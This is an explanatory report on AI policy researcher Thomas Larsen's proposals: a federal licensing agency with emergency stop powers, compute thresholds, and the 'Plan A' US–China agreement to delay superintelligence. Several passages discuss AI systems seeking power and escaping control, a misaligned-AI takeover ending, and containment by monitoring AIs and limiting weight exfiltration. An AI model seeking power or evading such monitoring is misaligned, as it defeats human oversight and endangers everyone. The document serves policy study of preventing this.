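# Thomas Larsen's positions on regulating frontier AI and pausing its development

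## Who Thomas Larsen is and why he wants governments able to stop AI development

Thomas Larsen is an AI policy researcher who wants governments to have the legal and technical means to stop development of the most powerful AI systems before one causes a catastrophe. He started out as a technical safety researcher. In 2023 he founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, and he now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. There he co-wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, and was lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which recommends an international agreement to slow AI development. Some of his positions are his alone, some were CAIP's, and six co-authors signed *Plan A*, so it matters who stated each position.

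His proposals concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building these systems takes vast amounts of *compute*, the computing power used to train and run a model, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Misalignment is more worrying in a *superintelligence*, an AI that would outperform the best human experts at virtually every task, because people could not easily correct a misaligned system that outthinks them. *Licensing* requires developers to get government approval before building or releasing certain AI systems. A *pause* is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable systems, and a *moratorium* is a pause ordered by a government.

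### From safety research to Washington

Larsen entered the field through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. According to his MATS profile, *Thomas Larsen*, he worked under John Wentworth in summer 2022 and Nate Soares in winter 2023, then continued at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long been pessimistic about controlling superhuman AI. He also did contract work for OpenAI, according to his Center for AI Policy staff biography, *Thomas Larsen*.

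Larsen left MIRI to found CAIP, which launched in June 2023. Its later director, Jason Green-Lowe, recalled that it started with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Larsen wrote on a funding platform that CAIP's primary goal was to get US federal legislation passed. He also hoped to widen the range of AI policies that politicians would consider. Replying to questions about the launch, he said CAIP might clash with other groups, blunder politically or polarise the issue, and that some senior people he had consulted were "bearish" on it for such reasons.

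Larsen was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) when it announced itself and began hiring in the autumn of 2023. He had become its Director of Strategy by March 2024, when he appeared on its podcast episode *#1* (16 March 2024) and co-wrote a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. He had left by April 2025, when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described him as CAIP's former executive director and a member of the AI Futures Project.

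CAIP closed not long after Larsen left. Green-Lowe reported that it had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and produced two editions of a model bill, but in 2025 he warned that it would close within 30 days unless donors gave more money. They did not, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was shutting down after two years of work. In the post-mortem *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former employee blamed hasty hiring, competing visions of the mission, and funders who preferred research to advocacy.

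Larsen is now one of two research leads at the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had done governance research at OpenAI, founded the project after leaving that company in 2024. The project says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also backed CAIP, and one large individual donor.

### The argument of September 2023

Larsen's reasoning is easiest to follow in an essay he wrote for an online debate about pausing AI, under his own name and with a note that colleagues at CAIP might disagree. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, made three claims:

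1. There is a significant chance that alignment is difficult.
2. Without powerful aligned AIs, the world needs to prevent anyone from building "catastrophe-capable" AI, his term for systems able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned or misused.
3. There is a significant chance, above 20%, of such systems by 2030.

Larsen conceded that scientists had reached no consensus on how hard alignment is, and he took his main evidence from Anthropic, a company that builds frontier AI. Chris Olah, a researcher there, had posted a simplified chart that assigned probabilities to different levels of difficulty for AI safety. Larsen read the chart as giving about a 40% chance that AI safety is harder than the Apollo programme, which he put at around a million person-years. Fewer than a thousand people were then working on AI safety, and at that rate a million person-years of work would take a thousand years.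 He concluded that even on Anthropic's "alleged views" it made sense to be ready to stop AI development, and he called himself more pessimistic than Anthropic.

The chart shows that people inside a leading laboratory took seriously the possibility that the problem was far from solved, which is all Larsen needed it to show. It is weak as a measurement because it recorded a guess, and person-years are a poor measure of a problem that one good idea might shorten or that no amount of labour might solve.

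Larsen's own pessimism rested on a more technical argument, which he made in forum comments. Training selects a function that does well on the training data, but many functions fit the same data and differ in what they do elsewhere. Larsen claimed that if the data are complicated enough, most of those functions behave badly in new situations, so a developer should expect to get a bad one. He took evolution as evidence that selection can go wrong in this way. His opponent answered that evolution and neural network training favour different kinds of solution, so evolution is weak evidence about neural networks. Larsen accepted that the two differ but thought this irrelevant, because he saw no reason to expect neural networks to favour benign solutions. He added that an AI's *abilities* could still carry over to new situations, because a learned algorithm can find patterns in the world that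 hold far outside its training. He admitted that he had no formal version of the argument, and much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof.

For the 2030 date he gave three kinds of evidence. One was a judgement by eye: another jump as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-4 could, he thought, reach catastrophe-capable AI. Another was a trend in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The compute available to AI laboratories was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of roughly 2.5. Multiplied together these give

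$$4 \times 2.5 = 10,$$

a tenfold increase each year. Six years of that come to $10^6$, the further factor of a million that Larsen expected by 2030. He also quoted experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was 90% confident that powerful AI lay five to twenty years away, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought general AI might be a few years off, OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and Anthropic gave broadly human-level AI a better than 10% chance within ten years.

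The quotations are weaker evidence than they seem. Bengio's range ran to 2043, Anthropic's figure is compatible with much less than 20% by 2030, and none of the four was talking about exactly the threshold Larsen had in mind. Larsen also questioned the trend in a later post, calling effective compute "importantly quite ambiguous" because the size of an algorithmic improvement depends on the benchmark and the scale of the model. He pointed out that someone could record a millionfold gain from switching to a newer architecture even if the real difference in capability was small. He preferred to talk about benchmark scores directly. His criticism casts doubt on the factor of a million, but not on the growth in raw compute, which the essay had counted separately.

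By 2026 Anthropic had built Mythos, a language model whose hacking abilities, by Larsen's account, alarmed US national security officials. Anthropic gave it first to trusted organisations so that they could harden their systems. Mythos weakens an objection from 2023, when some readers thought worries about AI danger were premature. One commenter on CAIP's launch announcement argued that existing types of language model could not plan or pursue objectives, so serious danger would require a new architecture.

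### From danger to "visibility" and "brakes"

Larsen's case for acting on the danger posed by hard alignment and short timelines rests on his claim that, without aligned AI, systems capable of causing a catastrophe must not be built. He reasoned that if developers are not on track to align their systems before those systems become dangerous, somebody has to be able to slow or stop them.

Larsen (2023), writing as CAIP's director to the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, argued that the government should have this role because some companies would never adopt voluntary safety standards. Those that did might set standards that were too weak, since companies have a financial incentive to keep scaling up even when the risks are severe. Competition makes this worse because each developer can gain an edge by spending less on safety.

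The essay called for two capacities. *Visibility* means that officials can tell when AI development is becoming dangerous, for instance through a body that tracks and forecasts capabilities and through legal protection for whistleblowers. *Brakes* are powers to prevent dangerous development, such as licensing, tracking of AI chips and emergency orders to shut a project down. Officials would need both capacities in order to recognize a danger and stop it. In 2023 Larsen wanted the brakes to exist but was not asking anyone to use them. He wanted researchers to spend any time gained by using them on making AI safe.

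An argument of this shape does not need much confidence in disaster. Larsen did no sum, but the figures he cited permit a rough one. Take a 20% chance of catastrophe-capable AI by 2030 and a 40% chance that safety is harder than Apollo, and treat the two as independent. The chance of facing both is

$$0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08,$$

or about one in twelve. A hard problem does not guarantee a catastrophe, so the risk on these numbers would be lower than that. On his own it was higher, since 20% was his minimum and he was gloomier than the chart. A person who thinks disaster unlikely can still want a government that is able to act on odds like these.

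Larsen's argument is most open to challenge on whether governments would use the power to stop AI development competently. He wrote that his measures would not guarantee safety and that they depended on a government willing and competent to act. A reader can accept everything he says about alignment and timelines and still expect a regulator to do more harm than good. Several people who commented on CAIP's launch feared an opaque bureaucracy that industry would capture. One participant suspected that these critics did not believe in the danger. Another replied that a bad policy is bad no matter who points it out. That seems right, because the claim that government should be able to stop AI development needs its own defence, which evidence about AI cannot provide. Larsen still had doubts about government in 2026, when he said that governments have historically been "pretty bad at doing things",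 especially at regulating technology they do not understand.

### Defensive AI as the alternative

Others who share Larsen's fears think developers should build aligned AI systems that detect and stop rogue ones, so that governments would not need the power to halt AI development. Larsen replied that this plan assumes we can align the defending systems. If alignment turns out to be hard, those systems would be as untrustworthy as the ones they are supposed to catch.

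The reply works well against a plan that needs superhuman defenders. It has less force against weaker or narrower systems that people can watch closely, which may be useful without being fully aligned. In his forum comments, Larsen had discussed a similar idea, which was to give an AI one decisive task that is too hard for humans. He thought the AI would have to be clever enough to do the task but too absorbed in it to reflect on its own goals, since reflecting would give it reason to seek power and escape. He considered alignment research especially difficult to delegate this way.

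Larsen has since moved somewhat towards the advocates of defensive AI. In the summer of 2026, he and his co-author Romeo Dean were interviewed on Reserve's investment podcast, *Buying Into the Singularity*. Larsen was enthusiastic about using AIs for alignment research and for checking that countries keep their agreements. He thought governments could rely on systems with "reasonable alignment properties", though he still wanted many talented humans working on alignment because he would not fully trust AIs with it. He had already written in 2023 that defending the world against dangerous AI would probably require powerful aligned AI in the end. He now differs from the advocates of defensive AI mainly over the order of steps. His plan uses government control to gain time to build aligned AI, whereas theirs has to succeed while the race is still on.

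### How his forecast has moved

The figure of more than 20% by 2030 dates from 2023. In the 2026 interview, Larsen gave a 10–20% chance that AIs would surpass humans at everything as early as 2027. His median for an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid acceleration he expects once AIs do most AI research, was roughly 2030. He allowed that it might not happen until later in the 2030s or even the 2040s, and gave a small chance that the current kind of language model "peters out". The 2023 and 2026 forecasts concern different events, so they can't be compared directly, but he now puts even odds by 2030 on something more extreme than the event he gave a more than 20% chance in 2023.

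His colleagues' forecasts have moved in the same direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that fully automates coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead shortened the forecasts slightly again and judged that events were running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Because these are close collaborators, their views add little independent support for Larsen's own dates, but they do explain the urgency of the group's proposals. If 2030 is the middle of the range, a government that waits for an obvious emergency before building its capacity may well be too late.

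Larsen also wants governments to guard against more dangers than he did in 2023. His essay that year focused mainly on misalignment, with misuse and racing as further problems. In 2026 he gave nearly as much space to the question of who would control an obedient superintelligence. He argued that a chief executive or president with such a system could coerce everyone else, and that rival states that saw this coming would have reason to start a war while they still could. Solving alignment would not remove either danger. This led him to broaden what he meant by visibility. He now wants the public as well as the government to see inside the AI companies, because a government that alone could do so would be well placed to seize what it found there.

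## A federal regulator that licenses advanced AI

In a 2023 essay, Larsen proposed a new federal agency that could both monitor advanced AI development and slow or stop it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made this its legislative proposal that year, while Larsen ran the organisation. CAIP published a full draft bill in spring 2024, when Jason Green-Lowe was executive director and Larsen was director of strategy.

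### Why a law rather than company promises

Larsen has made few explicit statements about voluntary company commitments. In the plainest, he warned the National AI Advisory Committee that voluntary standards would be patchy and weak. In the essay, he added that a well-intentioned developer could still fail to align its system because of "a race to the bottom or engineering errors".

Larsen named OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta as companies that the Center for AI Policy's (CAIP's) rules would cover, so he evidently did not think the leading laboratories' own policies were enough. CAIP was more direct in its *Release* (2024) announcing the draft bill, in which Green-Lowe said that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully".

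Companies sometimes hold back without a law, as Anthropic did when it limited the first release of Mythos. But Anthropic could not make its competitors do the same, and it now accepts part of the case for regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wrote that it had supported state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient". That is an argument for binding rules of some kind, though not necessarily for licensing.

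### How the agency would decide what to license

Larsen wanted the agency to keep domestic AI development "below an agreed upon risk threshold" and to prevent anyone from creating AI smarter than humans until there was a strong argument that such systems were safe. Under this rule, a developer has to show that a system is safe, and officials can refuse to allow it if they are unsure.

Larsen wrote that the agency would ideally license systems according to how much harm they could do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and tests on a finished model miss some of them. His example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model work through a problem in steps. People discovered such techniques after models were already on the market, so a model that passed its tests could become more capable later without new training.

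He therefore proposed combining several rough measures: compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the money spent on training, and predictions of capability. Each is unreliable on its own. One reader of CAIP's launch announcement noted that some academic models with more than 80 billion parameters performed far worse than smaller commercial ones. Another noted that training gets cheaper every year, so increasingly capable systems would fall below a fixed dollar limit. Larsen proposed letting the agency change the criteria itself, because AI advances faster than Congress legislates.

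Broad criteria will also cover harmless systems, so Larsen wanted a fast-track form for them. He expected the form to clear the vast majority of recommendation systems, self-driving software, weather models and image recognition systems.

Tracking hardware would make the licence enforceable. If the agency knew who owned the largest computing clusters, Larsen wrote, "no one will be able to build advanced AI in total secrecy". This would work only while advanced AI needs large clusters. Jules Robins, who read CAIP's later bill closely, objected that Google researchers had described a way to train a frontier model on scattered machines. The policy blogger Zvi shared the worry in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, but expected scattered training to remain inefficient for some time.

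### Emergency powers and supporting measures

If a system looked potentially catastrophic, the agency could order its developer to cease and desist. If the danger were wider, it could begin a moratorium on developing, deploying and spreading dangerous systems, which the President and eventually Congress could confirm. The agency could therefore act within days, while elected officials would decide on any long stoppage. Larsen wanted the moratorium to last until there were strong arguments that AI systems were safe. In a 2023 introduction, the Center for AI Policy called this a "stop button for AI" and said governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years.

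CAIP's 2023 proposal also included *strict liability* for severe harms, under which a developer pays for the damage even if nobody can prove it was careless. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about risks that officials have overlooked. It deters less when the damage would far exceed what the company could pay, so it works better alongside licensing than as a replacement for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would also impose strict liability on frontier developers, by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity.

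Larsen's essay called for whistleblower protection and for watermarks that would let officials trace an AI's output to its developer. He also wanted export controls tightened to cover the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier US limits.

### The dispute over thresholds in 2023

CAIP's first definition of frontier AI drew heavy criticism when the group launched in August 2023. A model met the definition if it passed any one of several thresholds, including a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and training on more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Readers replied that the model behind the free version of ChatGPT already scored about 70% and was nowhere near causing a catastrophe. One found 3,276 versions of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model, on a single website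 and asked whether the government would have to review each one. Another predicted that an agency facing thousands of such requests would either obstruct everybody or approve everything.

In the thread under the Center for AI Policy's announcement, Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He said the definition only determined which models the agency *could* refuse, and that he had deliberately set it well below the danger point. The 70% threshold was just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. Regulating anything weaker seemed pointless to him, since anyone could use Llama 2 instead. He also feared that if governments ever halted AI progress, people would continue it by improving the best open model, and he did not want to give up the power to stop them.

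Larsen conceded several details. He dropped the trillion-token threshold, promised to exempt open models already in circulation, and said CAIP would move to a tiered system in which less capable models needed only a report. He also reworded CAIP's claim that few developers would be affected to mention people who build on the big laboratories' models. These changes addressed much of the complaint about scope, but CAIP should have compared its numbers with the models in common use before publishing them.

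A more sympathetic reader explained why any fixed threshold has to be low. Suppose that a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP would be dangerous using 2023 algorithms, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed each year. Ten years later, a developer could reach the same capability with a thousandth of the compute, because

$$10^{24} \times 2^{10} \approx 10^{27}.$$

It would take about seven and a half years at the faster rate Larsen used in his essay, a factor of 2.5 a year. The reader concluded that CAIP's rules would affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, and that CAIP should admit it. Larsen's fast track would reduce the burden on these people, but the agency would still have authority over them.

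### The draft bill of 2024

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) was online by 11 March 2024, and CAIP announced it formally on 9 April. It is CAIP's text, and the announcement does not mention Larsen, but its structure follows his essay closely. It would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration under a head whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Zvi went through the draft section by section and found four tiers of concern:

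| Tier | Which systems it covers at first | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than $10^{24}$ FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least $10^{24}$ FLOP, unless a higher tier applies | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report on reaching 80% on a listed benchmark |
| High | A capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
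| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The $10^{24}$ line is close to where Larsen had drawn his in 2023. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and Meta trained the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. That comes to

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23},$$

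just under the limit. Zvi thought the limit should have been higher.

A forecasting service that trains a weather model would usually have no obligations to the agency, because most such models would use far less than $10^{24}$ FLOP. If its model were large enough to need a permit, the service could apply with a form less than two pages long, since weather forecasting was on the bill's fast-track list.

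A laboratory planning a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP to build the most capable model yet would have a much harder time. It would need one permit for its chips and another for the training run. For the training permit, it would have to state the model's maximum intended capabilities, explain why they were safe, and offer a theory of how they would develop during training. It would also need a plan for halting if the results departed from that theory, and safeguards against the model escaping. The agency would pick three judges at random from its own panel, and they would aim to decide within 60 days. They could refuse the permit or attach conditions such as outside audits or insurance, and the laboratory could appeal to a board and then to the courts. After training, the laboratory would need permission to keep the weights (the file of parameters that makes up the model) and to deploy the model to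 a particular set of users. For deployment, it would have to give evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" and show that it could monitor the model and shut it down.

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot do most of this, since anyone can copy the file, alter it and run it outside the developer's control. The draft told officials to weigh the benefits of open models and forbade them from refusing such models automatically. Zvi thought this was evasive, because an open model would fail most of the deployment criteria whatever its benefits. Larsen had been more direct in 2023, when he said that releasing the weights of frontier models was dangerous and that he wanted to stop future releases from advancing the capabilities of open models.

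A person who defied an emergency order, trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, or knowingly lied on an application faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying was only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Zvi pointed out that this gave a developer who expected a refusal a reason not to apply. A developer could not escape civil liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the misalignment.

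The emergency powers put time limits on the sequence in Larsen's essay. In his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe corrected a critic who had said the agency's powers would last six months. He wrote that they would lapse after two months without the President's approval. The President could declare an emergency for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress's approval. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights or order a general moratorium.

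### Could such an agency be trusted?

In his essay, Larsen anticipated the objection that US agencies have a poor record of writing safety standards. He replied that federal rules had made cars much safer, and that the agency could draw on experts from industry and universities and update its standards as the field changed. The comparison with cars gives him only limited support, because car regulators could learn from thousands of crashes a year, while an AI regulator would have to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. One reader of the launch announcement feared that slow officials would hold developers to outdated safety techniques and so make AI more dangerous. That concern applies mainly to detailed technical rules, and it largely disappears if the agency only stops projects, and does so rarely.

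To prevent industry capture, Larsen proposed rules on conflicts of interest, independent licensing judges with whom the agency's head could disagree only in public, and a "public interest" section to call out dangers the agency had ignored. Under the 2024 draft, senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Zvi worried that this was too harsh, and it would exclude many of the people best able to judge a frontier model. It also would not prevent capture by a school of thought. Tom McGrath, commenting on Larsen's essay, expected the agency to overrepresent either large technology companies or effective altruists, whose movement has funded much work on AI risk and whose beliefs about AI he did not share.

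The complaint about discretion is harder to answer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who broadly liked the essay, wrote that the proposal was hard to evaluate because everything depended on how well the regulator could tell safe systems from dangerous ones. The draft bill also let officials count an applicant's "reputation" when scoring an application, so an administration could turn down a company it disliked. Larsen argued that any fixed definition would soon be out of date. Zvi thought both sides had a point. He argued that precise rules have to be stricter to work because companies will look for ways around them, while flexible rules make favouritism easier.

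Events since then have weakened the argument that the government would have less discretion over AI without a licensing law. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Companies were facing refusals without the published criteria, independent judges and appeals that CAIP's draft would have given them.

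Some critics thought the whole scheme unlawful. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning it would require people to get permission before speaking. A defender of the 2023 proposal had answered the same charge by pointing to the regulation of drugs and weapons. That answer works if courts treat training a model as making a product, but it is much weaker if they treat training as speech.

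Larsen conceded that a new agency was "a big ask", but said politicians could adopt the proposals separately and could start with an office inside an existing department. CAIP soon had to scale back in a similar way. Its bill had no sponsor in Congress when it came out, and by July the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) had limited the group's requests for the year to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

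### What Congress was considering in 2026

Federal policy has since moved towards Larsen's position without adopting his licensing proposal. President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A House draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would give $100 million a year to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and have private auditors examine models after training. IAPP's *A view from DC* stressed that the draft included no licensing and no agency veto. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful overall as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

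Two bills from July 2026 include parts of Larsen's design. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would license the outside organisations that check developers' safety frameworks, but not the AI systems themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the emergency powers Larsen proposed. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after an incident such as a loss of control. Larsen wanted officials to be able to act before any such incident, based on what they learned from monitoring.

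Anthropic's confidential bill, which Politico published in October 2026, places the burden of proof on the government. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials could not tell whether a model was dangerous, they could keep it off the market under Larsen's licence but would have to allow it under Anthropic's bill.

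### From a detailed agency to an open question

The AI Futures Project's early advice on domestic policy put other steps ahead of a licensing agency. The advice came in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, and most of the project's staff "tentatively agree" with it. Marsh was fully comfortable with only two specific policies. One was a joint congressional committee that would spend two years investigating the possibility of an intelligence explosion, with the power to summon company leaders. The other was a chip policy that included a national registry of AI chips. Larsen had wanted his new agency to track hardware, but Marsh thought the government could probably start tracking it immediately under the Defense Production Act, which already lets it demand information from companies.

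Marsh took the objection about incompetence seriously. He thought almost nobody in government understood what the AI companies were trying to build, so he wanted Congress and the executive branch to hire people who did. He acknowledged that more expertise might also help bad regulation pass or help a president concentrate power, but he judged these to be smaller risks. He was much less sure about export controls than Larsen had been in 2023. A larger American lead might leave more time for safety work, or it might make the United States less willing to make a deal with China, and opinions within the project varied.

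Larsen became more tentative about the regulator. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published on 10 July 2026, the day after *AI 2040* came out, Larsen (2026) wrote that the team was "especially uncertain about" the scenario's US domestic governance, because it was a social and political question further outside their expertise. Although the scenario includes a sample regulatory process, he asked other people to design a regulator that would reason well, resist capture, have good internal incentives, and give those already in power some reason to create it. In 2023 he had answered the worry about capture with a list of safeguards, but he now treated it as a problem still to solve.

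He also suggested that someone write a detailed scenario for a "domestic-first" version of Plan A, one close to the sequence in his 2023 essay. The United States would regulate its own developers strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which he thought would require a long slowdown. Other countries might then regulate theirs too, and if they did not, the United States would turn to an international agreement.

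## An international agreement to monitor and limit AI development

Larsen's preference for regulating at home before negotiating abroad goes back to 2023. In that year's essay, he argued that domestic rules would not be enough in the long term, because people can build dangerous AI anywhere. He thought the United States had a substantial enough lead to regulate first, and other countries could follow as their systems approached the point of danger. He also thought tighter export controls could hold back badly governed countries for some time, because the West controlled most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

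### The "IAEA for AI"

For the later stage, Larsen sketched an international body that he called the "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One side would write safety standards for member countries' regulators to apply to developers, and the other would support safety research. He wanted it to back many lines of work in parallel, since none was sure to succeed and many would take years no matter how many people worked on them. He suggested a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, to run experiments on safety and control. He also listed theoretical work, mathematical proofs that a system is safe, and emulation of the human brain as a possibly safer route to AI. He expected the body to struggle to recruit officials who could tell which projects were promising.

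Its main tool for preventing danger would be a cap on the compute that anyone could hold without monitoring. Larsen illustrated this with a toy model that used the same yearly rates as his forecast: the compute needed to build dangerous AI falls about 2.5-fold, while the compute available to laboratories grows about fourfold. The body would have to keep the cap below the falling danger line, so a cap set just under that line has to fall with it. Over five years the two factors come to

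$$2.5^5 \approx 98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4^5 = 1024.$$

Over five years, the amount of compute anyone may own without monitoring shrinks about 98-fold, while a laboratory's own compute grows about a thousandfold. If the body began by letting anyone own 10,000 chips without inspection, it could allow only about 100 after five years and about one after ten. By then inspectors would be monitoring desktop computers, which is why Larsen wanted researchers to solve AI safety before a moratorium became "infeasible to maintain".

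A real cap would probably not have to fall as fast as the arithmetic implies. Researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, so limiting compute should also slow algorithmic progress. A limit on hardware would still get harder to enforce each year as algorithms improve, which is partly why the plan Larsen later helped write has a timetable.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

Two years later, Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes two ways a race to superintelligence might end. In the "race" ending, developers press on with a misaligned system and humanity dies out. In the "slowdown" ending, they stop to build a system they can oversee, but a small group of people ends up controlling superintelligence. Larsen and his co-authors recommended neither ending. Their goal was "predictive accuracy", and they also wanted the slowdown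 ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors present the deal as what governments should do rather than what they expect, but they do mean the later events in the scenario as predictions of what would follow if governments made the deal. Larsen told Axios in *First look* (2026): "We're currently on track for this really scary status quo." He wanted "carefully reasoned interventions" so that superintelligence would arrive "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of in a single year.

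Larsen did not do all of the technical work on the plan. According to Timewell, a consultancy, Romeo Dean led the research on verification, and Brendan Halstead led the modelling of secret AI projects that break the agreement.

### What the two countries would agree to

The scenario runs as follows:

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence |
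| January 2030 | After a pause to secure their systems, developers start scaling up again |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same rate and the same time |
| Mid-2030s | Developers stop at about the level of the best human experts |
| 2040 | Researchers are confident in alignment, and superintelligence follows |

Without the deal, the AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

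*Introducing Plan A* (2026) is the fullest short account of the terms. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, contributed some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the chips already in use. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so governments could order those firms to sell only to licensed customers and could station auditors in the factories. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The plan estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move these chips to licensed data centres. Each country could inspect the other's data centres and install equipment there to monitor what the chips were doing.

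Within each country, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compared this with how governments have long regulated foods such as eggs or milk. The comparison is fair for registration and domestic inspection, but it does not cover the harder part of the deal, letting a rival power's inspectors into a country's most valuable data centres.

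Existing companies would keep training and selling AI, but they would have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so outsiders could check their work. Publication would let other countries see whether a developer was breaking the rules. It would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, which the authors want because they fear that one company or government could use superintelligence to take power. Keeping the weights secret would stop anyone from copying a finished model and running it outside the monitored data centres.

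Developers would stop in the mid-2030s, at a level of AI that the authors think people could still contain. Alexander explained that the argument for safety relies mainly on control and does not assume the AIs are fully aligned. The AIs would work inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Governments would use these systems for an enormous amount of alignment research, and nobody would build a superintelligence until that research had succeeded. Alexander added that 2040 is partly a storytelling choice, and that if the aligned AIs of that year asked for much more time to be sure, people should give it to them.

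Other countries could join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Each country would regulate its own companies, as in Larsen's 2023 sketch. Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote up a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, also described what the authors call "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two countries might build them on neutral ground, with American centres in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

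### Covert projects

The authors do not expect inspectors to find every chip. They estimate that, if the United States carried out the plan competently, a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. They call this an 80% confidence interval, but it comes from their own modelling, because nobody has tried to count the world's chips in this way.

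The plan therefore relies on making a covert project too slow to be worth the risk. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million. Alexander reported the authors' calculation that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

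Larsen has published an estimate that allows a rough check. His best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. A project with 1.5% of the world's chips has one sixty-seventh of them. If his rule keeps holding as compute shrinks, an explosion that would take one year with all the chips would take

$$6^{\log_{10} 67} \approx 26$$

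years with the hidden ones. But no company would have had all the chips. If the leading one would have had a fifth of them, the covert project has about thirteen times less compute than that company, and the same rule gives seven or eight years. To get past a decade, the project would also need to have worse algorithms than the leading company, so the plan depends on slowing the spread of algorithms as well as on counting chips.

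In *Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen wrote that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remained. He asked whether governments or companies could do anything soon to make such projects much less viable. He also asked for a better estimate of the slowdown from reduced compute, since his own depends on how fast software is improving, which researchers disagree about.

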